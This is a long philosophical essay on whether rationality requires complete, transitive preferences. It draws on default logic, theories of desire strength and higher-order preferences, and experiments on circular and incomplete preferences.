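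Reasoning by rules cannot directly rid an agent of circular preferences, because she would have to lose a preference and, on Broome's account, reasoning only adds attitudes. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that it might still help indirectly. Reasoning might lead an agent to give up the grounds for a preference, so that the preference fades, or to form an explicit preference that displaces a less conscious one.

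Completeness fails for a different reason. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, with trivial exceptions, no set of rules can achieve completeness without sometimes making consistent attitudes inconsistent. Suppose Marta prefers a sabbatical to declining, and declining to the post. A rule such as "always come to prefer the post to a sabbatical" would rank that pair but make her preferences circular. To avoid this, she would need a rule that applied only when she had no view about the pair, and on Broome's account nobody can reason from the absence of an attitude.

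The theorem is better evidence about Broome's conception of reasoning than about what rationality requires. If the principle that we can't be required to do what we can't do showed that rationality can't require completeness, it would also excuse the academic's circular preferences among his three posts, since he can't reason his way out of them, and few people would accept that.

### Deriving which reason takes priority

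Logicians in artificial intelligence have long used rules that depend on what has not been established. In default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, a default rule supports a conclusion unless something contrary is established. If Tweety is a bird, we conclude that it flies, but we withdraw that conclusion if we learn that it is a penguin.

Default rules could fill the gaps in Marta's preferences without making them circular. She could adopt the rule "prefer the post to a sabbatical unless that conflicts with my other preferences", and a similar rule for every other pair. The resulting ranking would be complete and consistent but arbitrary, because nothing about the post or the sabbatical would support it. A ranking based on considerations Marta accepts would be more useful.

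Early systems for default reasoning either had an engineer set every priority by hand or gave priority only to the more specific rule. Brewka (1994) argued in *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic* that realistic applications need more, and let a system express priorities in the same language as its other statements. Lawyers reason this way when they argue that a later statute overrides an earlier one, or that federal law overrides state law. John Horty applied the idea to practical reasoning in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). He treats reasons as the premises of default rules, and an agent can use further default rules to determine which reasons take priority.

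Suppose Marta has taken the post. Her son is in a school play tonight, a patient on her ward is in danger, and a colleague qualified to treat the patient can cover for her. She accepts five default rules.

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Play | Her son is performing | Go to the school |
| Ward | There is an emergency on the ward | Stay at the hospital |
| Danger | A patient is in danger | Ward takes priority over Play |
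| Cover | A colleague can cover | Play takes priority over Ward |
| Qualified | The colleague can treat this patient | Cover takes priority over Danger |

Play conflicts with Ward, and Danger conflicts with Cover. Brewka's method first ignores the priorities and builds every set of conclusions that the defaults allow. It then discards any set that we could not rebuild by applying the rules in an order that fits the priorities stated in that set. This example has four sets, and each contains the conclusion that Cover takes priority over Danger, because no rule opposes Qualified.

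| Priority in the set | What Marta does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Play over Ward | Goes to the school | Survives |
| Play over Ward | Stays at the hospital | Discarded, since Play should apply before Ward |
| Ward over Play | Goes to the school | Discarded, since Ward should apply before Play |
| Ward over Play | Stays at the hospital | Discarded, since Cover should apply before Danger |

Marta should go to the play. She didn't start out ranking her son above her patients, and she still doesn't. If her colleague were not qualified, the last rule would not apply and two sets would remain, one in which Ward takes priority and she stays, and one in which Play takes priority and she goes. The system would not settle which takes priority, so an agent that reasons about its priorities in this way need not have a complete ranking of them.

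Such a conflict can also be settled without giving one reason priority over the other. Marta might have promised her son that she would disregard hospital business tonight. That promise would be a reason to disregard other reasons, which Raz called an "exclusionary" reason, and *Reasons as Defaults* extends the system to cover such reasons. It also covers "undercutting" considerations, which remove the support a reason gives without favouring the opposite conclusion. For example, if Marta learned that the ward's alarm was faulty, the alarm would no longer be a reason to stay, but the fault would not itself be a reason to go to a play.

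An ordering of single rules does not determine what Marta should do when several weaker reasons together oppose a stronger one. For example, her daughter might also be ill and her husband away. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, treat this problem, the accrual of reasons, separately from that of weights and priorities. If reasons add up, the system must represent their strengths as well as their order.

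Someone also has to supply the facts and the rules. Marta could defend Qualified with a still higher rule, but she would have to either accept that rule without deriving it or keep adding higher rules forever. Her reasoning would be just as valid if her highest rule put the hospital's reputation above everything else. To find out whether that is a good rule, she would have to think about what her work and her family are for, as she did when the hospital first offered her the post.

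## Whether a preference can be more rational than a stronger one

Marta could not use default rules to judge whether her highest rule was a good one. To do that, she would need a standard besides consistency for deciding when one want should take priority over another. People seem to rely on such a standard when they criticise themselves.

Owen smokes fifteen cigarettes a day and wishes he could stop. He knows what smoking does to the lungs, because his father died of it. After dinner he lights a cigarette anyway. We would naturally say that his desire to smoke is stronger but his desire to stop is more rational. Whether that can be true depends partly on what "stronger" means.

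### Three meanings of "stronger"

A desire can be strong because Owen feels it intensely, because it can make him act, or because he gives it a lot of weight when he ranks what matters to him.

On a long flight, Owen craves a cigarette intensely but does not light one. At breakfast, he lights one while reading the news and hardly notices. The breakfast habit has more power over what he does than the more intense craving on the plane. In the eighteenth century, Hume's *Of the causes of the violent passions* vividly separated calm passions from weak ones and violent passions from strong ones. Hume argued that a passion that has become a settled principle of action usually causes no agitation, because everything else has already given way to it. He also noticed that the same good causes a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is far away. This difference in distance applies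 to Owen, whose cigarettes are in his pocket while the disease he fears is perhaps twenty years off.

A preference's weight is also distinct from its strength. If someone asks Owen on a quiet afternoon, he ranks stopping well above smoking, and he would give up a holiday for a treatment that worked. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) points out that "what one most wants" can mean either the object of a person's strongest desire or the thing he values most.

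A desire's intensity or power doesn't show that it should take priority. John Rawls compared a compelling desire to a conviction, whose force doesn't show that it is true. Weight looks more relevant, since it expresses Owen's own view of what matters. But we still need to know why that view should have authority over his craving, and whether it could be mistaken.

### If people always prefer what they choose

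On the simplest revealed-preference view, Owen counts as having preferred smoking because he smoked. The preference a person acts on is then the strongest by definition. Watson notes that this measure of strength may be trivial. If "strongest" only means that the person acted on the desire, then saying he acted on it because it was the strongest explains nothing.

The definition also rules out weakness of will, which is acting against one's own judgement of what would be best. As he strikes the match, Owen thinks that he should not be doing this. If his preference is whatever he chooses, he has done what he preferred, regardless of what he thought he should do.

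Weakness of will is a conflict at a single moment, so a defender of the definition cannot explain it by pointing to Owen's choices at other times. At noon he gave his cigarettes to a colleague, and at eight he bought another packet. Perhaps he preferred not to smoke at noon and his preference had changed by the evening. People do reverse themselves in this way: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but would rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. But that would be a change between noon and eight. To describe a conflict at eight itself, we need some attitude Owen had then that differs from his choice.

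In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen similarly objected that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his view of what he should do and describe his actual choices. Someone who had no use for these distinctions, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". Every evening, Owen's choices differ from his view of what he should do, so no single ordering can represent both.

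### Calm desires that pass for reason

Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason and passion never conflict, so Owen's passion for smoking can't be overruling his reason. Reason, he thought, discovers what is true and what causes what. Owen can learn through reason that smoking causes cancer, but that would not move him at all if he did not care about cancer. Reason can't hold back a passion either, because only an impulse can oppose another impulse.

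Hume thought a passion could be called unreasonable only if it depends on a false belief about what exists or leads the person to choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, strictly speaking, the fault lies in the belief. If Owen smoked because he thought his brand was harmless, we could correct him, but he doesn't believe that. Hume accepted the consequence that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater".

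Hume also explained why people think otherwise. Some desires, such as the love of life or kindness to children, are so calm that people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. Reasoning is calm too, so people mistake one for the other. As Hume later put it, we say that reason makes people avoid a distant evil, though a near one causes horror and fear. On this view, Owen's wish to stop is a calm passion and his craving is a violent one. Hume called a character in which the calm passions usually prevail "strength of mind".

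This account can describe weakness of will, which the definition by choice could not. But calmness does not make a desire any better. Hume's own list of calm desires includes resentment, and someone who calmly plans a neighbour's ruin for years is no more reasonable for being calm. Hume would agree, since he did not think either kind of passion was more rational. People who criticise themselves for weakness of will do think one kind is more rational, so on his view they are confused.

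Modern critics question Hume's first step. A smoker's judgement that smoking is bad for him might create a desire to stop that he did not have before. Many Humeans reply that a motive always involves a desire. According to a review of R. Jay Wallace's *Normativity and the Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this claim is true by definition if "desire" only means "motivation", so it does not show where the motivation came from. Wallace thinks rationality requires people to adjust their desires to their beliefs about what is valuable.

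Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends the more definite claim that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. Owen can reason from "smoking causes cancer" to wanting to stop because he already wants to stay alive. Clear counterexamples are hard to find, because whenever someone seems to acquire a desire from a judgement alone, a Humean can suggest that she already had a general desire to do what is worthwhile. But because this reply is always available, the claim is also hard to confirm.

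### Preferences about preferences

Owen also wants to be rid of his craving. Harry Frankfurt made such desires about desires the basis of his account of persons in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, while a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. If someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act, he has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

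The last two can differ. A man curious about addiction might want to know what it is like to crave heroin, but not want to act on the craving. Owen's case is simpler, because he wants to act on his desire to stop. Frankfurt compared two addicts with the same craving. One hates it and struggles against it, so he is defeated when he gives in. The other, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", has no view about which of his desires he should act on, so giving in is not a defeat for him.

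Richard Jeffrey's *Preferences among Preferences* (1974) puts the idea in terms of preference. Owen prefers smoking to abstaining, but he would prefer to prefer abstaining. These do not contradict each other, because the first compares smoking with abstaining and the second compares preferences.

Sen's *Rational Fools* goes further and ranks entire rankings. Suppose Owen could smoke as he does now, smoke only at weekends, or stop. He would rank these options differently depending on whether he went by his craving, his enjoyment or his concern for his health.

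| Basis of the ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | As now | Weekends | Stop |
| Enjoyment | Weekends | As now | Stop |
| Health | Stop | Weekends | As now |

Owen might judge the health ranking best, the enjoyment ranking second and the craving ranking last. He could then regard a move from the craving ranking to the enjoyment ranking as progress, even if he never managed to put his health first. A theory that identified only his best ranking could not explain why this move was progress.

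The main difficulty is explaining why the higher attitude should have more authority. Watson asks whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires too. A second-order volition is still a desire, so adding it to the conflict only increases "the number of contenders". Owen would then have a desire to smoke, a desire to stop and a desire that the desire to stop should win, and he might not care whether this last desire was satisfied. If a third-order desire settles that question, the same doubt arises about that desire.

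Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He replied that a person can end it by committing himself decisively to one of his first-order desires, because the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson thinks this is arbitrary if it only means refusing to go any higher. If the commitment itself ends the regress, it could just as well be a commitment to stop smoking, and the higher orders would be unnecessary.

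Frankfurt's later articles rely on wholeheartedness, which means identifying with some of one's higher-order attitudes without reservation. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks this changes the subject from the question of which desires belong to a person to an ideal of psychic health. A wholehearted person is no longer in conflict with himself, but he may be wholehearted about something foolish, as Owen would be if he settled his conflict by embracing cigarettes without reservation.

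People's intuitions about such conflicts may not depend on which desire is higher-order. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe 2024) begins with a woman who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that her craving isn't part of her true self. Knobe then reverses the case. If a woman felt drawn to a sober life and wished she could enjoy heroin without that distraction, we would hardly conclude that her wish to enjoy heroin came from her true self. Perhaps we side with Owen's wish to stop because we think stopping is good for him, not because the wish is higher-order.

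Ranking preferences also raises a problem within decision theory. Suppose Owen's preferences between evenings take account of everything he cares about, and they put smoking first. A preference for abstaining would lead him to evenings he ranks lower. If he judges preferences by what they would lead him to do, he should want to keep his preference for smoking. He can consistently wish to lose it only if it has some other drawback, such as shame, or if, contrary to the supposition, his ranking of evenings leaves out something he cares about.

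Even if the wish is coherent, it may have little bearing on whether to smoke the next cigarette. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that second-order preferences do not trump first-order ones, and that they bear on an action only if the action helps to change or maintain a first-order preference. On this view, Owen's wish to lose his craving gives him a reason to buy nicotine patches, but it gives him a reason to refuse tonight's cigarette only if refusing will weaken the craving. Someone trying to break a habit can have that reason, but a condemned man who hated his craving and had one evening left to live would not.

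### Valuing something and wanting it

Watson distinguishes Owen's desires by their source. Some come from his judgement of what is worth doing. Others, such as hunger, anger or a craving for nicotine, arise and persist regardless of that judgement. Owen values stopping smoking but merely desires to smoke.

A person may desire something he doesn't value at all. Watson's example is a squash player who, in the middle of a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees nothing good in hurting his opponent, not even a good that other considerations outweigh. In other cases a person values what he desires, but the desire is out of proportion to the value he gives it.

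Owen could be in either position. If he thinks a cigarette after dinner is one of the pleasures of life, he will give up something he values by stopping, though he may gain much more. If he sees nothing in it, he will lose nothing. An unsatisfied craving would still make him miserable, but that only gives him a reason to get rid of the discomfort, which a nicotine patch would do as well as a cigarette. Watson contrasts this with satisfying a desire for something one values, where the point is to obtain the thing itself.

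Valuing also differs from obeying one's conscience. Someone may feel guilty about divorce because of his upbringing and yet see no good reason to stay married. Likewise, if Owen wanted to stop only because he had absorbed his mother's disapproval, that wish would be as independent of his judgement as the craving is. Frankfurt's account would still count it as a second-order volition.

Watson admits that it is hard to give a non-trivial account of valuing. To value something is partly to want it, so we can't easily distinguish the two by behaviour. He suggests that a person's values are the ends and principles he would put forward, when he is calm and not deceiving himself, as defining a good and defensible life. But a craving can temporarily affect someone's judgement. At eight in the evening Owen may sincerely think one more cigarette is worth it, although he thought otherwise at noon and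 will think otherwise tomorrow. We call the noon judgement his real one because he was calm at noon. A Humean will say that this only gives priority to the calm passions again.

Watson can reply that Owen judges stopping to be good and doesn't merely feel calmly drawn to it, so Owen can give reasons for his judgment and could be wrong about it. The reply is plausible, but it makes the authority of a person's values depend on the reasons behind them. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson also came to think his earlier view was too rationalistic, because people sometimes commit themselves fully to a course of action that they don't judge to be best.

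Watson's account does not guarantee a consistent ranking either. He allows that a person's values may contain ultimate conflicts, and that the person may not know what to say on some questions. Owen's values clearly favour stopping over smoking, but they might still leave two ways of spending the money he saves unranked.

### What would survive information and reflection

Another approach is to consider what Owen would want in better conditions. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a rich man who still dislikes buying luxuries because he grew up poor. Brandt thought the man could overcome this aversion by firmly reminding himself that his situation had changed.

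Critics find the example ambiguous. If the man avoids luxuries because he believes they will ruin him, learning the facts will cure him, but only by correcting that belief. If his aversion no longer depends on any belief, he may know how rich he is and still have it. Owen's craving is like this second kind of aversion. He thinks about his father's illness every day and still wants to smoke, so his craving seems to pass the test and count as rational.

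Vivid information can also remove a desire that Owen ought to keep. A film of a lung operation might put him off smoking, but it might also put him off an operation he needed. A desire that survives such exposure is durable, but durability may be just another kind of strength. A test based on persuasion has the same weakness. *Rational choice* connects irrationality with what someone could be talked out of, but a patient tobacco salesman might talk Owen out of his wish to stop smoking.

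Michael Smith's version in *The Moral Problem* (1994) replaces exposure with advice. Owen has reason to do what a fully rational version of himself, acting as his adviser, would want him to do in his actual circumstances. The adviser has no false beliefs, knows all the relevant facts and has desires that fit together as well as possible. The standard is what the adviser wants for Owen, which can differ from what he wants for himself. He may have no cravings and so be able to keep cigarettes in the house for guests, but he would want Owen to throw his away.

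The answer then depends on what makes the adviser fully rational. If information and coherence are enough, his advice may still depend on the desires Owen started with, and another smoker's adviser might recommend smoking. Smith hoped that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, but coherence doesn't guarantee this. If we instead require a fully rational adviser to care about Owen's health, we assume the standard we were trying to find.

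In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick tried to extend the formal conditions by listing 23 constraints on rational preferences, starting with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms or some similar set. Others concern preferences about preferences, desires that would not survive knowledge of their causes, and goals a person knows she has no feasible way of reaching. He also thought that, other things being equal, a rational person wants whatever she needs to make rational choices at all, which would count against wanting to be dead for no reason.

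One condition on any preference for X over Y is that the person must have some reason to prefer X, have some reason to prefer having that preference, or be willing to switch to the opposite preference for a small gain. Owen's craving easily satisfies this condition because smoking gives him pleasure and relief, and his wish to stop easily satisfies it too. The condition excludes stubborn preferences that nothing supports, but it doesn't help us compare two preferences that each have something in their favour. With the longer list of conditions, Owen might also be able to satisfy one only by violating another, and he would then need to rank the conditions.

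### Where coherence stops

Many of these proposals ask a person to make his attitudes consistent with one another. We can test how much that helps by returning to the academic and his three posts. He can become consistent by reversing any one of his three circular preferences.

| Preference he reverses | His new ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Full over associate | Associate, assistant, full |
| Associate over assistant | Assistant, full, associate |
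| Assistant over full | Full, associate, assistant |

Each repair produces a complete and transitive ranking with a different post first. The other three strict rankings require him to reverse two preferences. If he wants to change as little as possible, he can exclude those, but he still has three to choose from. He could also become indifferent between all the posts. The axioms rule out his present preferences but don't determine which alternative he should adopt.

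The problem gets worse with a longer cycle of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back. Each step adds negligible pain, so he prefers each setting, with the extra money, to the one below it. But at the highest settings he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0. Smokers sometimes reason in the same way, since no single cigarette makes a noticeable difference.

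If he prefers 0 to 1,000, his preferences form a circle of 1,001 comparisons. Reversing any one of them leaves a consistent ranking, and every setting on the dial comes first in one of these rankings. Some of the rankings are absurd. For example, if he reverses only his preference for 1 over 0, he will rank 0 first, 1,000 second, 999 third and so on, with 1 last. Like the others, this ranking is complete and transitive, but we reject it because of what we know about pain and money.

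Owen's case is worse in one respect, because his preference for smoking and his wish to lose it have different objects and so violate neither transitivity nor completeness. To count them as conflicting, we have to add a requirement that first-order preferences agree with second-order ones. He could meet this requirement by ceasing to want cigarettes or by ceasing to mind that he wants them. Requiring that the first-order preference always be the one to change would give the higher order the authority that Watson questioned.

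### Whether a wider web of attitudes can decide

A Humean can reply that these examples include too few attitudes. Real people have many, and a repair that looks as good as another in a table may fit the rest of a person's mind much less well. Owen wants to live to see his daughter grow up. He resents what he spends on cigarettes, feels short of breath on the stairs and is ashamed when he smokes near the children next door. If he no longer minded smoking, he would have to give up these attitudes too or explain them away. If he stopped smoking, he would lose some pleasure and some company at work, but little else would have to change.

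The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal by Anna Kusser, who sees criticizing preferences as fitting together the roles they play in choice, introspection, welfare and values. It adds that some of these roles may be incompatible, as Sen argued about welfare and choice.

Wider coherence may also discourage changes made only to restore consistency. Elijah Millgram imagined a car salesman who makes himself like the useless accessories his company sells, to help him sell them. When the company lays him off, it offers him a car with all the accessories. He remembers why he came to like them and does not act on the preference. If Owen trained himself not to mind smoking, only to end his inner conflict, he might likewise be unable to take his new attitude seriously. But this protection is limited, because he might forget how he acquired the attitude or adjust enough of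 his other attitudes to make it fit.

The appeal to a wider web narrows the choice for many people, but it needs a rule for deciding which repair fits best, and the axioms do not supply one. Counting attitudes won't work, because we can count Owen's concern for his daughter as one attitude or as a hundred, much as we could describe an option more or less finely. He could give up whatever matters least to him, but then he must compare the weights of his attitudes on a common scale. If we measured weight by how strongly each attitude influences his conduct, the craving would have the most weight.

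The outcome also depends on the preferences a person starts with. Iris smokes just as much, but her friendships and best memories involve cigarettes, she has little interest in living past seventy, and she minds smoking only because her doctor nags her. The smallest change that would make her preferences consistent is to stop listening to the doctor. A consistent Humean accepts this and says that Iris has no reason to stop smoking. Some critics, including Broome, have asked whether a Humean can criticise inconsistency at all, given Hume's claim that preferring one's acknowledged lesser good is not contrary to reason.

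Others conclude that only substantive reasons can settle the matter. These are facts that count for or against a preference whether or not it fits the person's other attitudes. Dietrich and List distinguish such normative reasons from the reasons that motivate people. In their example, the danger of reckless driving is a reason for a driver to give up his preference for it, even if the danger does not motivate him. Similarly, the fact that smoking causes an early and painful death may be a reason for Iris to stop.

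Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a well-known case for this view. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and his preferences can be complete, transitive and wholehearted. Most people still find them irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony.

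Philosophers who accept substantive reasons can treat incoherence as part of failing to respond to reasons, rather than as a separate kind of fault. Fink describes such a view of structural irrationality, which is having attitudes that don't fit together. On this view, when Owen's preferences conflict, at least one of them probably goes against the reasons he has, and those reasons determine which one he should change.

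This view needs an account of what the reasons are. Rawls held that rationality requires impartial concern for all parts of one's life, so Owen should not discount lung disease merely because it would come later. Parfit himself questioned this, because Owen at seventy may have different interests and only faded memories of his life now, and so might count for the present Owen somewhat as another person does. A Humean will add that such principles only express the desires of the people who find them obvious.

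Even if there are substantive reasons, they may not be enough to rank an agent's preferences. The facts about disease weigh heavily against smoking, so Owen has a good reason to lose the craving rather than the wish. The academic has no comparable fact to go on. Prestige and money are both sensible things to want in a job, so even if the man who is indifferent to Tuesdays is irrational on substantive grounds, those grounds may still allow all three repairs of the academic's circle.

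## Experiments on human preferences

Nadia, Owen and the academic are invented, so they are not evidence of how common their kinds of preference are. Experiments can show whether real people have consistent rankings, whether they accept the axioms when someone explains them, and whether breaking the axioms leaves them worse off. But experiments can't by themselves show what rationality requires, because people might all be irrational in having circular preferences, or all be mistaken in endorsing transitivity.

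### Circles and changing minds

In an experiment May published in 1954, students chose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Most students' choices fitted a ranking, but a sizeable minority chose in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. These circles all ran in the same direction. Random slips would have produced circles in both directions, so these students probably shared a way of comparing the partners. But each student saw each pair only once, so we can't tell whether any of them would have made the same choices again.

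The psychologist Amos Tversky ran the best-known experiment on circular preferences in 1969. He used five gambles, in which a larger prize always came with a smaller chance of winning. Neighbouring gambles had almost the same chance of winning, so he expected people to choose the one with the larger prize. The chances of the first and last gambles differed too much to ignore, so he expected people to choose the one more likely to win.

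Shoppers could easily follow a rule like this. BSPS's *Accuracy and Coherence* gives an example with three cars.

| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

Suppose a buyer chooses the safer of two options unless the other is at least $1,000 cheaper. She picks A over B and B over C because the first is safer in each pair, but she picks C over A because C is $1,200 cheaper.

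Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to circular choices. Each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, with other gambles mixed in so they would not remember their earlier answers. He counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this standard, some people's preferences were circular.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that this standard can make preferences look circular when they are not. They imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to that day's building.

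| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni center | Library |

She picks the alumni center over the library on two days out of three, the library over the coffee shop on a different two, and the coffee shop over the alumni center on another two. She has a consistent ranking every day, but her majority choices form a circle, as Nadia's three wants did.

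Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. Whenever a person with a consistent ranking puts X above Y and Y above Z, she also puts X above Z. So the percentage of times she chooses X over Y, plus the percentage for Y over Z, minus the percentage for X over Z, can't exceed 100. The professor scores 100 and passes. Someone who chose X over Y and Y over Z 90% of the time, but X over Z only 70% of the time, would score 110 and fail, even though her majority choices fit a ranking.

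Six of Tversky's eight subjects exceeded this limit, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using an updated version of Tversky's gambles and two new sets of gambles. Each student made 818 choices. Only two of the 54 data sets significantly exceeded the limit, and both came from the same student. We would expect two or three to do so by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers also reanalysed 107 data sets, including May's, that pooled many people's choices, and found four significant violations.

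Passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. A person who switches back and forth between circular preferences and their reverse will choose each option in a pair about half the time and pass easily, though her preferences are never transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that some mixture of circular preferences might fit their data, but they prefer the simpler explanation.

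Birnbaum (2011) questioned how they model changes of mind, pointing out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that their method assumes a person draws a ranking afresh for every choice. The rival approach assumes that she keeps the same preferences throughout a block of questions and sometimes answers wrongly by accident. *Risky decision making* reports that researchers who take this approach have also failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. By contrast, Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals had circular majority choices of the kind their model predicted. The professor's case shows why such majorities are not decisive, but a rule like the car buyer's would explain why people's choices go round in the predicted direction.

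Stable circular preferences therefore seem to be uncommon, at least when people choose between gambles. But this doesn't show that people have the single lasting ranking that decision theorists usually assume. Regenwetter and colleagues explain the data by assuming that a person's ranking can change from one choice to the next. Someone whose ranking keeps changing may also pay to swap an option and later pay to swap it back.

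### Letting people say they don't know

Tversky's subjects had to pick a gamble every time, so his experiment could not reveal gaps in their rankings. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, therefore gave people four possible answers: they ranked the first gamble higher, ranked the second higher, ranked the two exactly the same, or did not know how they ranked them.

The gambles depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One paid $9 if it was not a verb and $11 if it was. People compared this gamble with others, such as one that paid $8 or $13. They made 50 comparisons with all four answers available, and the same 50 when they had to choose between the gambles. The researchers recruited the main sample of 639 people online.

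To give people a reason to answer honestly, the researchers used each person's answers, except "don't know", to estimate her preferences, and paid her according to what the estimate implied she would choose in a new question. A person could therefore improve the estimate by reporting the preferences she had, and avoid distorting it by answering "don't know" when she had none. If the researchers had instead picked a gamble at random after each "don't know", a person who liked leaving things to chance might have given that answer just to get the random pick.

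About 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know. Those people said so in 3.3 of the 50 comparisons on average, and nobody did so more than 17 times. Across everyone, people gave this answer in only about 3% of comparisons.

These people do not seem to have confused gaps with indifference. When a gamble appeared against itself, 93% said they ranked the two the same and under 1% said they didn't know. They tended to report indifference between similar gambles and gaps between very different ones. Their answers also mostly fitted the theory of gaps. If someone can't rank a gamble against the $9 or $11 one, and a third gamble pays more than the first whatever the word is, she shouldn't prefer the $9 or $11 gamble to the third. When people had a strict preference in such cases, it agreed with the theory 87% of the time.

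Nielsen and Rigotti also asked where the gaps came from. A person might be unsure how likely a verb is or how much risk she is willing to take, just as Nadia might be unsure whether the museum will close or what an evening at home is worth to her. Among people who were uncertain about the chance of a verb, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were certain. When the researchers told new groups the exact probability, 37% still reported one. Most of the gaps therefore seem to concern tastes, which better information about the odds would not settle.

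Gaps became much more common when the researchers made the gambles harder to understand. They gave 200 more people a few comparisons with missing amounts or complicated formulas, and 76% reported a gap at least once. Many of these gaps would presumably have closed if the researchers had supplied the missing numbers. Even in the main experiment, people typically took only about ten seconds to answer "don't know". The experiment is therefore better evidence for what Sen calls tentative incompleteness than for gaps that remain after a person has finished reasoning.

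### What forced choice hides

When the same people had to choose, about 4.0% of their choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of their strict preferences when they could decline to rank the options. Including violations that involve indifference raises the 1.7% figure to 3.3%.

Gaps and ties in people's preferences explain only part of their circular choices. Under forced choice, 29% of the transitivity violations involved a pair that the person had elsewhere called equal or impossible to rank, compared with 22% of the comparisons that respected transitivity. We would expect a larger difference if gaps and ties were the main cause.

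People also contradicted themselves when forced to choose, picking the other gamble in 14% of the cases where they had reported a strict preference. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps in their preferences that people don't know about. If we count these gaps, 98% of the sample had incomplete preferences.

Random mistakes could produce that figure. Someone who answered more than 40 questions twice, and made random mistakes on 14% of them, would almost certainly reverse herself at least once. We know that some people were careless, because when one gamble paid more than another whatever the word was, they said they preferred the better one only 89% of the time. People reversed themselves most on the questions where others said they didn't know, with correlations of about 0.8. This is stronger evidence that they lacked a ranking, but those questions were evidently hard,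 and a person can make a mistake on a hard question even if she has a ranking.

### Other ways to detect a gap

The share of people with gaps depends heavily on how researchers look for them. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people pay a little to postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure sum. Someone who was merely indifferent would have no reason to pay, and the researchers concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete. Like Karni and Vierø, they measured a gap by the range of sure sums a person couldn't rank against the lottery, but they divided it by the difference between the lottery's two prizes. If a lottery pays $20 or nothing and someone can't rank it against any sum from $7 to $9, the measure is 0.1.

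Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues used a similar method with headsets instead of lotteries, and 35% of their subjects paid to put off the decision. Like Nielsen and Rigotti, they found that people chose more consistently when they did not have to choose immediately. Someone may pay to wait because her preferences don't rank the headsets, but she may also do so because she expects to learn which one she prefers.

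Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, had people choose between a bet on an event with unknown odds and a lottery with the same prizes and a stated chance of winning. People could also choose a mixture, which gave them a 50% chance of getting the bet and a 50% chance of getting the lottery. Suppose someone with a complete ranking thinks the bet is as good as a lottery with a 40% chance of winning. She should take the bet when the lottery's chance is below 40% and the lottery when it is above 40%, so she has reason to choose the mixture only when the chance is exactly 40%. Someone whose ranking has a gap may choose the mixture over a range of stated chances.

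But some people like to randomise, and they would choose the mixture over a range too. Cettolin and Riedl asked people whether they would pay to keep it. A person who strictly prefers the mixture should pay a little, while a person who chose it because she could not rank the other two options may refuse. About half of the subjects chose the mixture several times but sometimes refused to pay. Cettolin and Riedl report that mistakes and distorted views of probability can't explain this pattern.

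Some experimenters have found far more gaps, and others far fewer. In a survey of earlier work, Nielsen and Rigotti list an experiment from the 1980s in which about 10% of people were undecided and one from 2015 in which 87% were unsure at least once. In the 1980s experiment, the experimenter chose for anyone who said they did not know. In the 2015 experiment, people also had to name a definite switching point, so they lost nothing by admitting that they were unsure. We can conclude that many people have some gaps, but not what share do.

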